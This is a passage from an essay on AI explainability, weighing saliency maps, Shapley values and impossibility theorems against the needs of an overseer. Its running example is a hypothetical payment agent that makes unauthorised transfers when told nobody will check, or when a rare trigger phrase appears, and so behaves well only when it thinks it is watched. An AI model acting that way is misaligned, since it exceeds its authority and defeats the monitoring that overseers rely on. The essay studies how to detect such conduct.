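Elisha and colleagues use the highest-scoring other label from the same group as the foil. This is reasonable for a benchmark of thousands of photographs, but it would be risky for the payment agent, because the overseer is asking about what the model should have done and the runner-up depends on what it nearly did. The runner-up to the transfer might be the same transfer from a different account, and the heatmap would then explain the choice of account.

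Tan and colleagues could choose better foils because their benchmarks came with correct answers. An overseer has to get the equivalent of a correct answer from another source, such as the firm's rule that the agent must ask before paying a new supplier. Software can help by suggesting foils. When Yin and Neubig computed heatmaps for 10,000 foils to the same word, linguistically similar foils tended to produce similar heatmaps. For a male pronoun, for instance, the female pronouns formed a group. An overseer might therefore need to look at only a few kinds of contrast, but would still have to pick the one that matters.

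The foil also has to be something the model scores at the same point in its output. "Transfer" and "ask the user first" may each take dozens of tokens to carry out, and a heatmap of the kind described here compares them only at the token where they first differ. Tan and colleagues leave contrasts between whole steps to future work, and some methods that look inside the model already compare entire aligned and misaligned completions. All of these methods need someone to specify what the agent should have done instead, and they cannot compute a contrast if nobody has thought of that alternative.

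## Causal explanation and what-if questions

Once an overseer has picked a foil, the next step is usually to find out what would have brought it about. Suppose the payment agent transferred the money rather than asking the user first. Would it have asked if the prompt had left out the statement that nobody would check? Would it have asked if it had had no access to an account? On an influential philosophical account of causal explanation, an explanation has to answer what-if questions like these.

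### Explanations that hold under intervention

The philosopher James Woodward set out this account in 2003. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023), it begins with the claim that C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention is an experimental change to C that can affect E only through C. A randomised drug trial is a standard example, because the coin toss that decides who gets the drug can affect a patient's recovery only through the drug.

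A causal explanation needs a true rule linking the cause to the effect, and the actual value of the cause, which together imply the effect. The rule must also correctly describe how the effect would have differed if the cause had been different. This last condition excludes irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills does not get pregnant, but he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either, so the pills don't explain why he didn't.

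The rule doesn't have to hold everywhere. Hooke's law says that a spring's force is proportional to its extension. This is true only until the spring is stretched too far, but within that range the law still explains the force. Explanations also differ in depth. On Woodward's account, an explanation is deeper if we can use it to answer more what-if questions. Galileo's law gives the speed of a body falling near the Earth's surface. We can use Newton's law of gravitation to work out that speed too, and also how fast the body would fall if the Earth were heavier or the body were much higher up.

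The payment agent's transfer score, f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), has a short and complete explanation. The agent transfers money when the prompt both says that nobody will check and gives access to an account, and this prompt did both. An overseer who knows this can work out what the agent would have done if one or both statements had been missing.

### Where saliency maps fall short

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman applied Woodward's account to AI in 2022. He defined an explanation of a model's output as a generalisation that matches the model, within a chosen margin, on the actual input and on at least one other input where the output is different. A single counterfactual is not enough without such a generalisation. If we hear that a window would have survived a slower baseball, we understand why it broke, because we can guess the rule that glass breaks when a ball hits it above a certain speed.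 The window would also have survived if the Earth had been heavy enough, but this is baffling until we learn that the ball would have dropped to the ground first.

Buijsman argued that saliency maps (input heatmaps) don't meet this standard, because they show which pixels are relevant but not how the output depends on them. In his example, a classifier labels a photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel "banana", but gets it right when the shovel is red or blue. A heatmap that highlighted the shovel would be accurate, but it wouldn't show whether the shovel's shape or its colour caused the error. "The picture is mostly yellow" is a better explanation if it is true, since it also covers pictures without a shovel.

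Buijsman did not conclude that the maps are useless. If a tank detector's heatmap highlights the sky, its developers know without further explanation that something is wrong. Viewers can also infer a rule from a map. One classifier relied on human fingers to recognise tench, probably because anglers hold this fish up for photographs. But viewers have to supply the rule themselves, and studies he cites found that people struggle to generalise from saliency maps and usually generalise wrongly from Shapley scores.

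A defender of heatmaps could point out that a complete attribution contains a rule, namely that the output equals the baseline output plus the scores of all the features present. LIME fits a rule of this form. Completeness guarantees that the rule is right for the actual input and the baseline, so it may even count as a minimal explanation by the letter of Buijsman's definition. But the rule can be wrong for the inputs in between. The heatmap for f is (½, ½), so under this rule removing one statement would lower the output from 1 to ½, when it actually falls to 0.

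### Two agents with the same heatmap

Now compare f with a different agent, whose score for the transfer is

g = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

This agent's score is 1 if the prompt contains either statement or both. As before, the overseer is looking at the prompt with both statements, (1, 1), and the baseline is the prompt with neither, (0, 0).

On the straight path from the baseline, g = min(1, 2α). The gradient of g is (1, 1) until α = ½ and (0, 0) afterwards, the reverse of the order for f. The average is still ½ for each feature, so integrated gradients give (½, ½) again. For Shapley values, whichever statement is added first raises g from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. With f, the second statement accounted for the whole increase. Averaging over the two orders gives each statement ½ for both functions.

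| | Agent f | Agent g |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both statements | 1 | 1 |
| Output with account access only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with "nobody will check" only | 0 | 1 |
| Output with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients at (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Shapley values at (1, 1) | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Interaction score | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the overseer removes "nobody will check" from the prompt and leaves the account access in place. Agent f stops making the transfer, but agent g still makes it. Agent f misbehaves only when the prompt says it is unwatched, so it would pass any test in which the prompt says it is being watched, while agent g would fail. The agents have different problems that need different remedies, even though their heatmaps are identical.

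The gradient does distinguish the agents, but its values for g are misleading. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses the same function as g to show the problem. The function is flat at (1, 1), so the gradient is (0, 0), which suggests that nothing in the prompt mattered, even though the agent would not have acted without at least one of the statements. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, fixes this by measuring from a baseline, as integrated gradients do, and gives each of g's statements ½. But it also gives each of f's statements ½, so the fix removes the only difference between the agents' heatmaps.

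We can think of the gradient as a rule that holds over a limited range, like Hooke's law. For these two agents, the range is wide enough to predict the effect of deleting one statement correctly, but not the effect of deleting both. In general, the gradient isn't guaranteed to hold even that far. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model with output 1 − e^(−5x). At x = 1 its gradient is only about 0.034, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by about 0.993.

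SHAP's population baseline can also distinguish the agents. If each statement appears independently in half of the firm's prompts, f's scores are (⅜, ⅜) and g's are (⅛, ⅛). g's scores are lower because it transfers money on three prompts out of four, so a transfer on this prompt is less unusual for it. But this result depends on how often the statements appear. If each statement appears in 60% of prompts at f's firm and 20% at g's, still independently, both agents make the transfer on 36% of their prompts and both heatmaps are (0.32, 0.32).

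### Scoring pairs of features

The obvious repair is to score the two statements jointly as well as separately. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, start from the following quantity, where F(12) is the output with both features present and F(∅) the output with neither:

F(12) − F(1) − F(2) + F(∅)

For f this is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1, and for g it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Here, a positive score means that both statements were needed, and a negative score means that either one was enough. If the features don't interact, the score is zero.

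Their index lists these pair scores alongside scores for single features. Agent f gets 0 for each statement and +1 for the pair, while agent g gets 1 for each statement and −1 for the pair. Both lists add up to 1, as completeness requires. *InstaSHAP* (2025) explains that ordinary Shapley values divide every interaction equally among its members, so each statement gets 0 + ½ from f and 1 − ½ from g, and the heatmaps match. The list with pair scores, together with the output at the baseline, determines all four outputs of each agent, so for two features it answers every what-if question about adding or removing them. Dhamdhere and colleagues still regard plain attributions as useful, but point out that they "don't reveal the logic of the network beyond base feature importance".

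Interaction scores become harder to interpret with three features. Consider an agent that makes the transfer if the prompt contains at least two of three statements. When the third statement is absent, the other two behave as they do in f, and their score is +1. When it is present, they behave as they do in g, and their score is −1. The older Shapley interaction index averages these scores and gives every pair a 0, even though the statements interact. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (2020) describes this failure for majority voting in general, and adds that the index of Dhamdhere and colleagues doesn't capture the sign of the interaction. A score for all three statements together would help, but a complete list of scores for n features has 2ⁿ entries.

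The sign of the interaction score can mislead even with two features. Oh (2026) notes in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* that a function like f can get the same score as a function like g if one of its conditions is unmet. Suppose the prompt given to f says that nobody will check but gives no account access, while the baseline prompt gives access but doesn't say that nobody will check. The formula then gives 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1, the same as g's score. But here "nobody will check" has no effect because account access is missing, not because another feature is already enough to produce the output.

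To address this, Oh measures each feature's effect twice, once by adding the feature to a background input and once by removing it from the actual input. In f, adding the statement "nobody will check" alone has no effect, but removing it from the full prompt changes the output, so Oh's method labels it "amplified". In g, adding the statement alone changes the output, but removing it from the full prompt has no effect, so the label is "redundant". Other labels cover features whose effects the context switches off or reverses. In tests on functions with known logic, interaction values alone never distinguished a switched-off feature from a redundant one, while the labels identified such cases about three quarters of the time.

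Oh also gives some idea of how often the problem arises in practice. Across eight real tabular datasets and six model families, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels. The labels also cover differences other than the one between f and g, and they depend on how small an effect the analyst chooses to ignore, so this figure doesn't measure how often heatmaps confuse agents like f and g. Shrikumar and colleagues found less trouble with images of handwritten digits, where integrated gradients did about as well as gradient × input. This suggested to them that flattening like that in g was uncommon in that data.

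A 1,000-word prompt contains 499,500 pairs of words and many more groups of three. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, report that earlier interaction methods could handle only about 20 inputs. SPEX handles about 1,000 by assuming that few of the possible interactions matter and searching for those. On three tasks with long texts, it reconstructed language models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give each input a single score. Interaction scores are therefore a practical option for prompts, provided that few interactions matter for the behaviour the overseer cares about. However, the result is a list of word groups, which a heatmap of single words cannot display.

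### Deleting a feature and running the model again

If an overseer can run the agent, it is simpler to delete "nobody will check" from the prompt and look at the output. One run is enough to tell f from g. Comparing heatmaps for several prompts would also work, since the heatmap for a prompt with account access alone is (0, 0) for f and (0, 1) for g. But making that heatmap involves running the agent without "nobody will check", and the output of that run already distinguishes f from g.

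Deleting either statement alone leaves g's output at 1, so someone who tried only single deletions could wrongly conclude, as with the gradient, that neither statement mattered. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) call a feature necessary for an output if changing it alone would change the output, and sufficient if keeping it fixed preserves the output whatever happens to the other features. Each statement is necessary but not sufficient in f, and sufficient but not necessary in g.

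They also use a weaker notion, "actual cause", from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern. Roughly, a feature is an actual cause if it makes a difference to the output under some setting of the other features. Both of g's statements qualify, since each would have made a difference if the other had been absent. Giving them equal credit is therefore a reasonable way to divide responsibility for the transfer, but it doesn't show what a deletion would do.

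Mothilal and colleagues found that, on three datasets about income and credit, the features LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of the datasets, it was easier to reverse predictions by changing features outside the top three than by changing any of the top three. This comparison is slightly biased against the rankings, because there are more features outside the top three to change. Still, a loan applicant who used the top-ranked features to decide what to change could easily choose the wrong ones.

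It also matters how the overseer removes the statement. They could cut the sentence, replace it with an irrelevant one of the same length, or replace it with "an auditor reviews every transfer", and the agent might respond differently to each change. Cutting the sentence also shortens the prompt and shifts the words after it, which may affect the output independently of the sentence's meaning. Woodward's definition of an intervention rules out such side effects. Filling the gap with a vector of zeros, a common baseline for text, may produce an input unlike anything in the training data, in which case the output partly reflects how the model handles strange inputs.

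Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking what you want to measure differences against. For an overseer worried about what an agent does when unwatched, the natural reference is a realistic prompt in which the agent is told that somebody is watching.

### Setting a feature and observing it

The disagreement over SHAP's two versions also comes from the choice of intervention. Only one version gave a score to "the office is closed", words that the agent ignores but that always accompany "nobody will check".

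Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, trace the discrepancy to the difference between observing a feature and setting it. If we *observe* that a prompt mentions a closed office, we can infer that it also says nobody will check. If we *write* those words into a prompt, nothing else in the prompt changes. Causal theory has separate notation for the two cases, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

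observing: E[Y | X = x]  setting: E[Y | do(X = x)]

To calculate the second quantity, the analyst fixes the chosen features and draws the others from their usual joint distribution, ignoring how they normally depend on the fixed values. This is the gap-filling version of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee had presented it as an approximation to the observational version, and the SHAP software used it that way. Janzing and colleagues consider it the right quantity to calculate and the observational version the wrong one.

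The smallest example from Janzing and colleagues is a model that outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, with data in which the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) the observational Shapley values are (¼, ¼) and the interventional ones are (½, 0). They also ran experiments on linear models, where they took the correct score to be a feature's weight times its distance from its average. The interventional values came closer to this score, but for a linear model the score is the interventional value, so the experiments can't show which of the two quantities people should want. That choice has to rest on the argument about setting and observing, which is convincing for what-if questions about the model's input.

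Gap-filling runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which Aas, Jullum and Løland object to. For example, a prompt might say the office is closed but omit the sentence that always goes with it. Unusual combinations can be useful to an overseer who wants to know what an agent would do in a situation that has not yet come up, but they are a problem when they make no sense and the model's response is arbitrary.

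### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of real things from the numbers fed into a model, and their argument is only about the numbers. Suppose the firm's scheduling software adds "nobody will check" to the prompt whenever the office is closed. Closing the office would then lead to an unauthorised transfer, even though the agent ignores the words "the office is closed". An engineer editing the prompt can safely leave those words in, but a manager deciding whether to close the office has to consider what the software would add.

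*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers scores for the manager's question. The method sets features one after another and uses causal knowledge about how they affect each other, so that a feature also gets credit for its indirect effects. Someone has to supply that knowledge, because it is about the firm, not the model. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws on Woodward's account to conclude more generally that different kinds of explanation identify different points where people can intervene on an AI system.

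Causation can even run in opposite directions in the model and in the world. In van Fraassen's story, the tower's height determined the length of its shadow. In a program that estimates a tower's height from a photograph of its shadow, the shadow determines the estimate. A heatmap that highlights the shadow would be right about the program, but it wouldn't explain why the tower is that tall. The distinction is less obvious in a medical insurance model that Oh examined, where smoking had a large effect on the predicted cost and its interaction with the other features changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. This is a finding about the model, and it would take other evidence to show that anything similar happens in the body.

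A model's behavior also depends on its training data, and an input heatmap doesn't show that influence. Some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because their training data consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces. Adding more darker-skinned faces reduced the gap considerably. No change to a single input photograph would have revealed this cause, because testing for it requires changing the training data.

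### If models are mathematical objects

Buijsman later gave up the causal part of his view. In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, which uses the facial recognition case as one of its examples, he argues that a machine-learning model is a mathematical object. It approximates a function, and as software it is an abstract specification that many different computers could run. Strictly speaking, a function doesn't cause anything, even though electrical events in a chip cause other electrical events. Explanations of a model's outputs are therefore closer to those in mathematics than to those in physics.

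Buijsman keeps the what-if requirement even for mathematical explanations, which don't obviously have to pass a test about interventions. On his account, heatmaps still have to meet it, even though it is a mathematical fact that f has integrated gradients of (½, ½). He restates Woodward's conditions for an intervention without the word "cause" and finds that a change to a model's input can satisfy them. The analyst sets the input, so it no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. The change affects the output only through the function, and it leaves everything else that affects the output alone.

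Without appealing to causes, it is harder to say why inputs explain outputs and not the other way round. Equations can be read in both directions, and some programs calculate the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. Buijsman answers that software has a built-in order of execution. Any computer that runs the model calculates the output from the input, and changing the output afterwards would not change the input.

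Other philosophers would keep the word "causal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Woodward's approach counts an explanation of a computation as causal if it correctly describes how outputs vary under interventions on inputs. The disagreement matters little for heatmaps. The outputs of f and g depend on their inputs in different ways, so the two agents need different explanations whether we call the dependence causal or mathematical.

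Buijsman allows for explanations that involve no change to an input. For example, a theorem shows that, apart from special cases, no risk test can satisfy three common definitions of fairness at once when the groups it compares have different rates of a disease. The theorem explains why developers keep running into a trade-off between the definitions. It limits what any possible test can do, whereas a heatmap describes one output of one model and rules out very little, as f and g show.

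Later work is more favorable to heatmaps in one respect, since Buijsman includes feature-importance methods among the tools that examine what a model would output if its inputs were different. That is a fair description of how an analyst calculates Shapley values. To get the exact values for f and g, the analyst runs each agent on all four prompts, and those four outputs answer every what-if question about the two statements. The formula then averages the outputs into two scores, from which those answers can't be recovered, so an overseer would learn more by asking for the outputs.

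## What can be proved about inferring behaviour from attributions

Agents f and g have identical heatmaps for the same prompt, yet removing "nobody will check" stops one of them and not the other. These two small formulas don't prove much, because such pairs might be rare among real models, or a cleverer way of reading heatmaps might tell them apart. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that, for a large group of methods, no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

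### Reading a heatmap as a test

They treat the reading of a heatmap as a hypothesis test, much like a medical test. The overseer has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near a particular input, such as whether the agent would stop making the transfer if the prompt left out "nobody will check". A test is any rule that takes the attribution and returns an answer, and the rule may toss a coin. Two numbers describe how good it is:

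sensitivity = the lowest chance of answering "yes", over all models for which "yes" is right

specificity = the lowest chance of answering "no", over all models for which "no" is right

Sensitivity and specificity are both worst cases over a whole class of models. Someone who ignores the heatmap and answers "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Guessing at any other rate also gives a sum of 1, so a heatmap is useful in this sense only if using it gives a sum above 1.

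With f and g in the class, it can't. The right answer is "yes" for f and "no" for g, but the overseer sees (½, ½) in both cases. If the rule answers "yes" to that heatmap with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p. The theorem extends this to every attribution method that is complete and linear, where linear means that the scores add when models add. If the class of models is rich enough, then for any test based on such a method

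specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Integrated gradients and SHAP are complete and linear. Neural networks easily satisfy the richness condition. Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to describing a model's local behaviour, finding spurious features (features the model relies on though they have no proper bearing on the task), and identifying recourse (what a person could change to get a different decision).

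### Bending the model away from the example

The proof builds a pair like f and g for any score and any local behaviour. A model with one feature illustrates this. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline x = 0. Completeness then fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0).

We now fix how each model behaves near the input, x = 1. Between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1, model A has slope 1 and model B has slope −1, and both output 1 at x = 1. Their outputs at x = 0 are still free, so we set both to −4 and connect the pieces with straight lines. Each model's score is then 1 − (−4) = 5, even though increasing x slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. If we had set the outputs at x = 0 to 6 instead, both scores would have been −5, with the same slopes near the input.

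A network built from max(0, ·) units can compute any bent line of this kind. For a model with many features, we can add up one such function per feature. Integrated gradients and Shapley values score each function separately, so we can choose each feature's score and local behaviour independently. If the baseline is a population of inputs rather than a single input, we bend the model where those inputs lie, provided enough of them lie away from the example.

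So completeness, the property that was supposed to make the scores meaningful, disconnects them from the model's local behaviour. A complete attribution has to account for the whole change in the model's output between the baseline and the input, and the output can vary in any way between those two points.

### The gradient, and a family of polynomials

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. It is 1 for model A and −1 for model B, which is correct for both. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient succeeds at these tasks when the changes in question are small enough, which for A and B means up to 0.1 in either direction. This is an advantage over more elaborate methods, but it helps less with prompts, because deleting a word is seldom a small change to the numbers a language model receives.

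A second result concerns how often the scores mislead. In one simple family of polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong at least a quarter of the time. The proof uses a baseline whose mean is zero. A similar problem arises with an even simpler, quite ordinary function, x². If a model outputs x² and the baseline is 0, the score is also x², which is never negative. But for any negative x, increasing x lowers the output. If inputs are as often negative as positive, the sign is a wrong guide to the effect of an increase half the time.

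This result guarantees only that the inferences are wrong at least a quarter of the time. A coin flip is wrong half the time, so the scores could still carry some information about direction. The result is useful because it doesn't depend on a model deliberately built to make the scores fail.

### Trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained neural networks, some for tabular data and some for images, to test whether these results matter in practice. As in the theory, a rule turns a method's score for a feature into an answer about recourse or spurious features. The network's outputs on altered inputs provide the correct answer, so the rule's sensitivity and specificity can be compared with the line that guessing would give.

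On tabular data, local methods such as the gradient did better than the complete and linear ones, as expected from the theory. On images, all the methods were near chance, including the local ones.

The image result is the more worrying of the two because the theorem doesn't predict it. A method that the impossibility proof doesn't cover can still fail. The experiments do counter the suspicion that models like A and B exist only in theory, though they don't show how a method would perform on a different task. Someone who only wants to know whether a classifier relies on the animal or the background needs less from a method than these tests require.

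### What an explanation rules out

The hypothesis test needs a particular question, and a heatmap that fails on that question might still be informative about something else. Günther, Szabados and colleagues answer this objection in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2026; first released in 2025, revised in November 2026) by asking whether an explanation gives the user any information about the model's other predictions.

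Their definition starts with what the user already knows, represented by a class of functions to which the model must belong. Seeing the prediction for one input rules out every function that gives a different output there. Seeing the explanation rules out every remaining function that would have received a different explanation. Now draw a random sample of other inputs and list all the combinations of outputs that the remaining functions can produce on it. **An explanation is informative if, with some positive probability over the sample, it removes at least one combination that the prediction alone had left possible.**

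This is a weak requirement. An explanation meets it even if it restricts the model only in a tiny region around the input, as long as random inputs sometimes fall there. The requirement also differs from faithfulness. Günther and colleagues give the example of an "explanation" that only repeats the prediction, which is perfectly faithful but rules out nothing.

Even for an agent as simple as the payment agent, the prediction and Shapley scores do not fully determine behaviour. Suppose the overseer knows only that the agent's output depends on which of two statements the prompt contains, so that four numbers describe it completely, one per prompt. The prediction gives one of the four. If the Shapley scores are measured from the prompt with neither statement, subtracting their sum from the prediction gives the output on that baseline prompt. The difference between the scores equals the difference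 between the outputs on the two single-statement prompts. The heatmap (½, ½) therefore shows that the agent treats the two statements alike, which rules out an agent that responds to account access alone. The overseer still does not know the output that the two single-statement prompts share, and this is the number that distinguishes f from g.

With ten statements, there are 1,024 outputs. The prediction fixes one and the heatmap supplies ten equations, which leaves 1,013 numbers free.

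### Complex models, simple models

For models with continuous inputs and no limit on their complexity, the heatmap loses even this little information. Günther and colleagues prove results in pairs, one for a complex class of models and one for a simpler class.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions; all polynomials | functions with bounded slope and curvature; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
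| SHAP (gap-filling version) | decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual (some input with a different label) | continuous functions; decision trees of any depth | decision trees of limited depth |

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, and its depth is the greatest number of tests it applies to any one input.

The proof for gradients also reshapes a function, but close to the example instead of far from it. It starts with any function that gives the right prediction and any finite sample of other inputs. Almost surely, none of these inputs coincides with the example, so some small ball around the example contains none of them. Inside that ball, we can reshape the function to have the required gradient without changing its outputs on the sample. The gradient therefore rules out nothing about those outputs.

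The gradient can be uninformative even when the model is nearly linear. If the user knows that the model is exactly linear, the prediction and the gradient together determine it completely. But if the model may also have wiggles too small to matter in practice, the gradient may describe only a wiggle. How informative the gradient is depends on how fast the slope can change, so limiting how steep the function is doesn't help.

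This is consistent with the earlier result that gradients succeed for small enough changes, because "small enough" depends on the model. Every differentiable function has some neighbourhood around each input in which its gradient is a good guide, but a user who knows nothing else can't tell how large that neighbourhood is, or therefore whether any other input of interest falls inside it.

SHAP's failure is more surprising than the gradient's because SHAP draws on more of the input space. The version that fills in missing features runs the model on inputs that share at least one feature value with the example. A deep enough tree can put each sampled input in a separate tiny region that contains none of the inputs SHAP uses. The tree can then fit any outputs on the sample without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ regions, so this stops working once the sample has used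 them up.

SHAP is uninformative even for sums of one-feature functions, if those functions are trees of unlimited depth. SHAP should work best on such sums, because it returns exactly what each feature contributed at the given input, relative to its average contribution. But that doesn't constrain what the feature would contribute at any other value.

Any finite number of gradients or SHAP explanations is still uninformative for the complex classes, because the same reshaping can be applied around each explained input in turn.

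As the last row of the table shows, an explanation can be "uninformative" under this definition and still tell the user what they wanted to know. The definition measures whether an explanation generalises, but a counterfactual gives the model's label on only one other input. If inputs are continuous, a random sample almost never hits that point, so the counterfactual counts as uninformative. An overseer who wants to know what the agent would have done without one particular sentence can get a complete answer by running it on the prompt with that sentence removed. That answer would still count as uninformative if inputs were continuous.

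### Restoring the missing information

The positive results are as useful as the negative ones, since they indicate what to add. Go back to models A and B, which both had a score of 5 but opposite slopes at the input. Suppose a developer can guarantee that the slope changes by at most β for each unit of x. The score is the average slope between 0 and 1, and a short integration shows that it can then differ from the slope at x = 1 by at most β/2:

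| score − slope at the input | ≤ β/2

With β = 2, a score of 5 means the slope lies between 4 and 6, so the output must rise. Both A and B are now impossible, because each has a sharp corner at 0.9. A score of 0.5 means the slope could be anywhere between −0.5 and 1.5, so the overseer still can't tell which way the output moves.

The guarantee can be local. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with two numbers, a radius and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Establishing those numbers means checking the model everywhere within the radius, not just at one point. For a large network, that may be harder than computing the heatmap.

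Some added facts still leave an explanation uninformative. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) applies a closely related test to counterfactuals. Suppose a rejected loan applicant learns that they would have got the loan at a certain higher income, and at any income above that. For continuous functions this still isn't informative, because it covers only a single line of inputs, along which only income varies. The applicant would need to know that the decision is stable across a region, either around the counterfactual or around their own application.

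Some evidence from image classification is consistent with this. Günther and colleagues cite earlier findings that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers often look like noise, while people can often interpret the gradients of classifiers trained to resist small perturbations. They leave to future work the question of whether their theorem explains this difference.

### How much the theorems settle

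Both sets of theorems describe worst cases. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over a class of models, and an explanation counts as uninformative if functions in the class could produce it while behaving in any way at all elsewhere. But training doesn't pick at random from the functions a network could compute. If it tends to produce smooth functions, heatmaps may be a better guide to behaviour than the worst case suggests.

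This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems show that heatmaps are always wrong, but Günther and colleagues don't interpret them that way. They describe heatmaps and similar explanations as useful heuristics for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. Their proofs cover only tabular data, and they leave text and language models for later work.

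The reply that trained networks are smooth enough is weaker for an overseer. Smoothness depends on the particular network, and the near-chance results on images suggest that it isn't safe to assume. An overseer is also trying to find out whether this model is unusual, and a test that works on typical models but has no guarantee on unusual ones is poorly suited to that job.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023) reply differently in *Sum-of-Parts*. They find the impossibility theorem unsurprising for highly non-linear models and attribute the problem to scoring each feature separately. For each possible set of features, they predict the effect of inserting the set by adding up its features' scores, and they measure the total error across all sets. For agent f, the scores (½, ½) are off by ½ when either statement is inserted alone, so the total error is 1, and no other pair of scores has a lower total.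 A single score of 1 for the two statements as a group has no error.

You et al. prove a lower bound on the error of single-feature scores for simple polynomials, and in their calculations the bound grows exponentially with the number of features. Scores for suitable groups of features bring the error to zero, but finding those groups is the hard part. Their system learns the groups by adding trained components around an existing network, so the groups explain the combined system's predictions rather than those of the original network. An overseer judging an agent already in use would need to distinguish between the two.

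It is also possible to drop one of the theorem's conditions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider completeness overly restrictive and keep only linearity. They start with simple functions that are constant inside a region and zero outside it, decide what the attribution for each should be, and add these up to get attributions for more complicated models. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to methods without completeness, but it also didn't apply to the local methods that did poorly on images, so each new method still has to be tested on a task.

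### A positive result about SHAP

SHAP can guarantee answers to some questions. People often average the size of a feature's SHAP values over a dataset and discard the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) examines whether this is sound.

SHAP values, as usually computed, do not reliably show whether a function depends on a feature. In one counterexample, the data lie on a ring and the function clearly varies with the first of its two features, yet that feature's SHAP value is zero at every point on the ring. This can happen because SHAP fills in missing features with values that create points off the ring, and the function's outputs at those points can cancel out the effect of its outputs on the ring.

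The remedy is to compute SHAP values for those combinations as well. If a feature's SHAP value is zero for every combination of values that the features can take separately, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of those combinations, and the converse also holds. A version of this result covers SHAP values that are small but not zero. In practice, the analyst shuffles each column of the data independently before running Kernel SHAP. The guarantee holds even if Kernel SHAP approximates the true Shapley values badly.

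This doesn't conflict with the result that many explanations are no better than one. Günther and colleagues ask what a finite number of explanations can rule out with certainty, and leave high-probability conclusions to future research. Bhattacharjee and colleagues ask a narrower question and average over the whole distribution.

The averaging also makes rare behaviour easy to miss. Imagine an agent that makes an unauthorised transfer whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, which happens in one prompt out of 10,000. The phrase raises the output from 0 to 1, but the average size of its SHAP value is only about 0.0002. An analyst would discard it and, consistent with the theorem, this would barely change the agent's predictions on average.

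### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. For example, to find out whether increasing a feature would raise the output, one can increase the feature and observe the output. They conclude that once the task is clear, this simple approach can outperform many more complex attribution methods.

They estimate that it takes about 20,000 model evaluations for ten features, and the number grows exponentially as features are added. Computing exact Shapley values for ten features against 20 background inputs takes a similar number (1,024 × 20 = 20,480). But the exponential growth rules out an exhaustive search over a long prompt.

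How much this matters depends on what the overseer wants to know. To learn what deleting one statement would change, the overseer can delete it and run the agent once, or a few dozen times if its output is partly random. But no feasible number of runs can establish whether there is *any* prompt on which the agent would move money without permission, and neither can a heatmap of a single prompt.

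## Explanation relative to a purpose

An overseer who deletes a sentence from a prompt and runs the agent again learns whether the agent's behavior changes, which no heatmap is guaranteed to show. Defenders of heatmaps can accept this and the theorems, and still reply that many false models in science explain things. The ideal gas law helps explain why a balloon swells as it rises, although it treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. If physicists may leave out what doesn't matter for their purpose, perhaps people who design heatmaps may too.

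### The rationalisation objection

Some critics say that after-the-fact methods *rationalise* a model's output rather than explain it, by supplying a plausible story for an output the model reached in some other way. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who holds that such explanations must be wrong and that people should stop using black-box models where the stakes are high.

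The philosopher Will Fleisher replied in 2022, taking as the main example LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Fleisher first states the objection as an argument:

1. The explanation is itself a model, and it computes a different function from the network.
2. It is imperfectly faithful, because it sometimes predicts a different output from the network's.
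3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.
4. So explanations of this kind don't give people a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two premises. A simple model that matched the network everywhere would make the network unnecessary. He rejects the third premise, because respectable scientific models have both defects.

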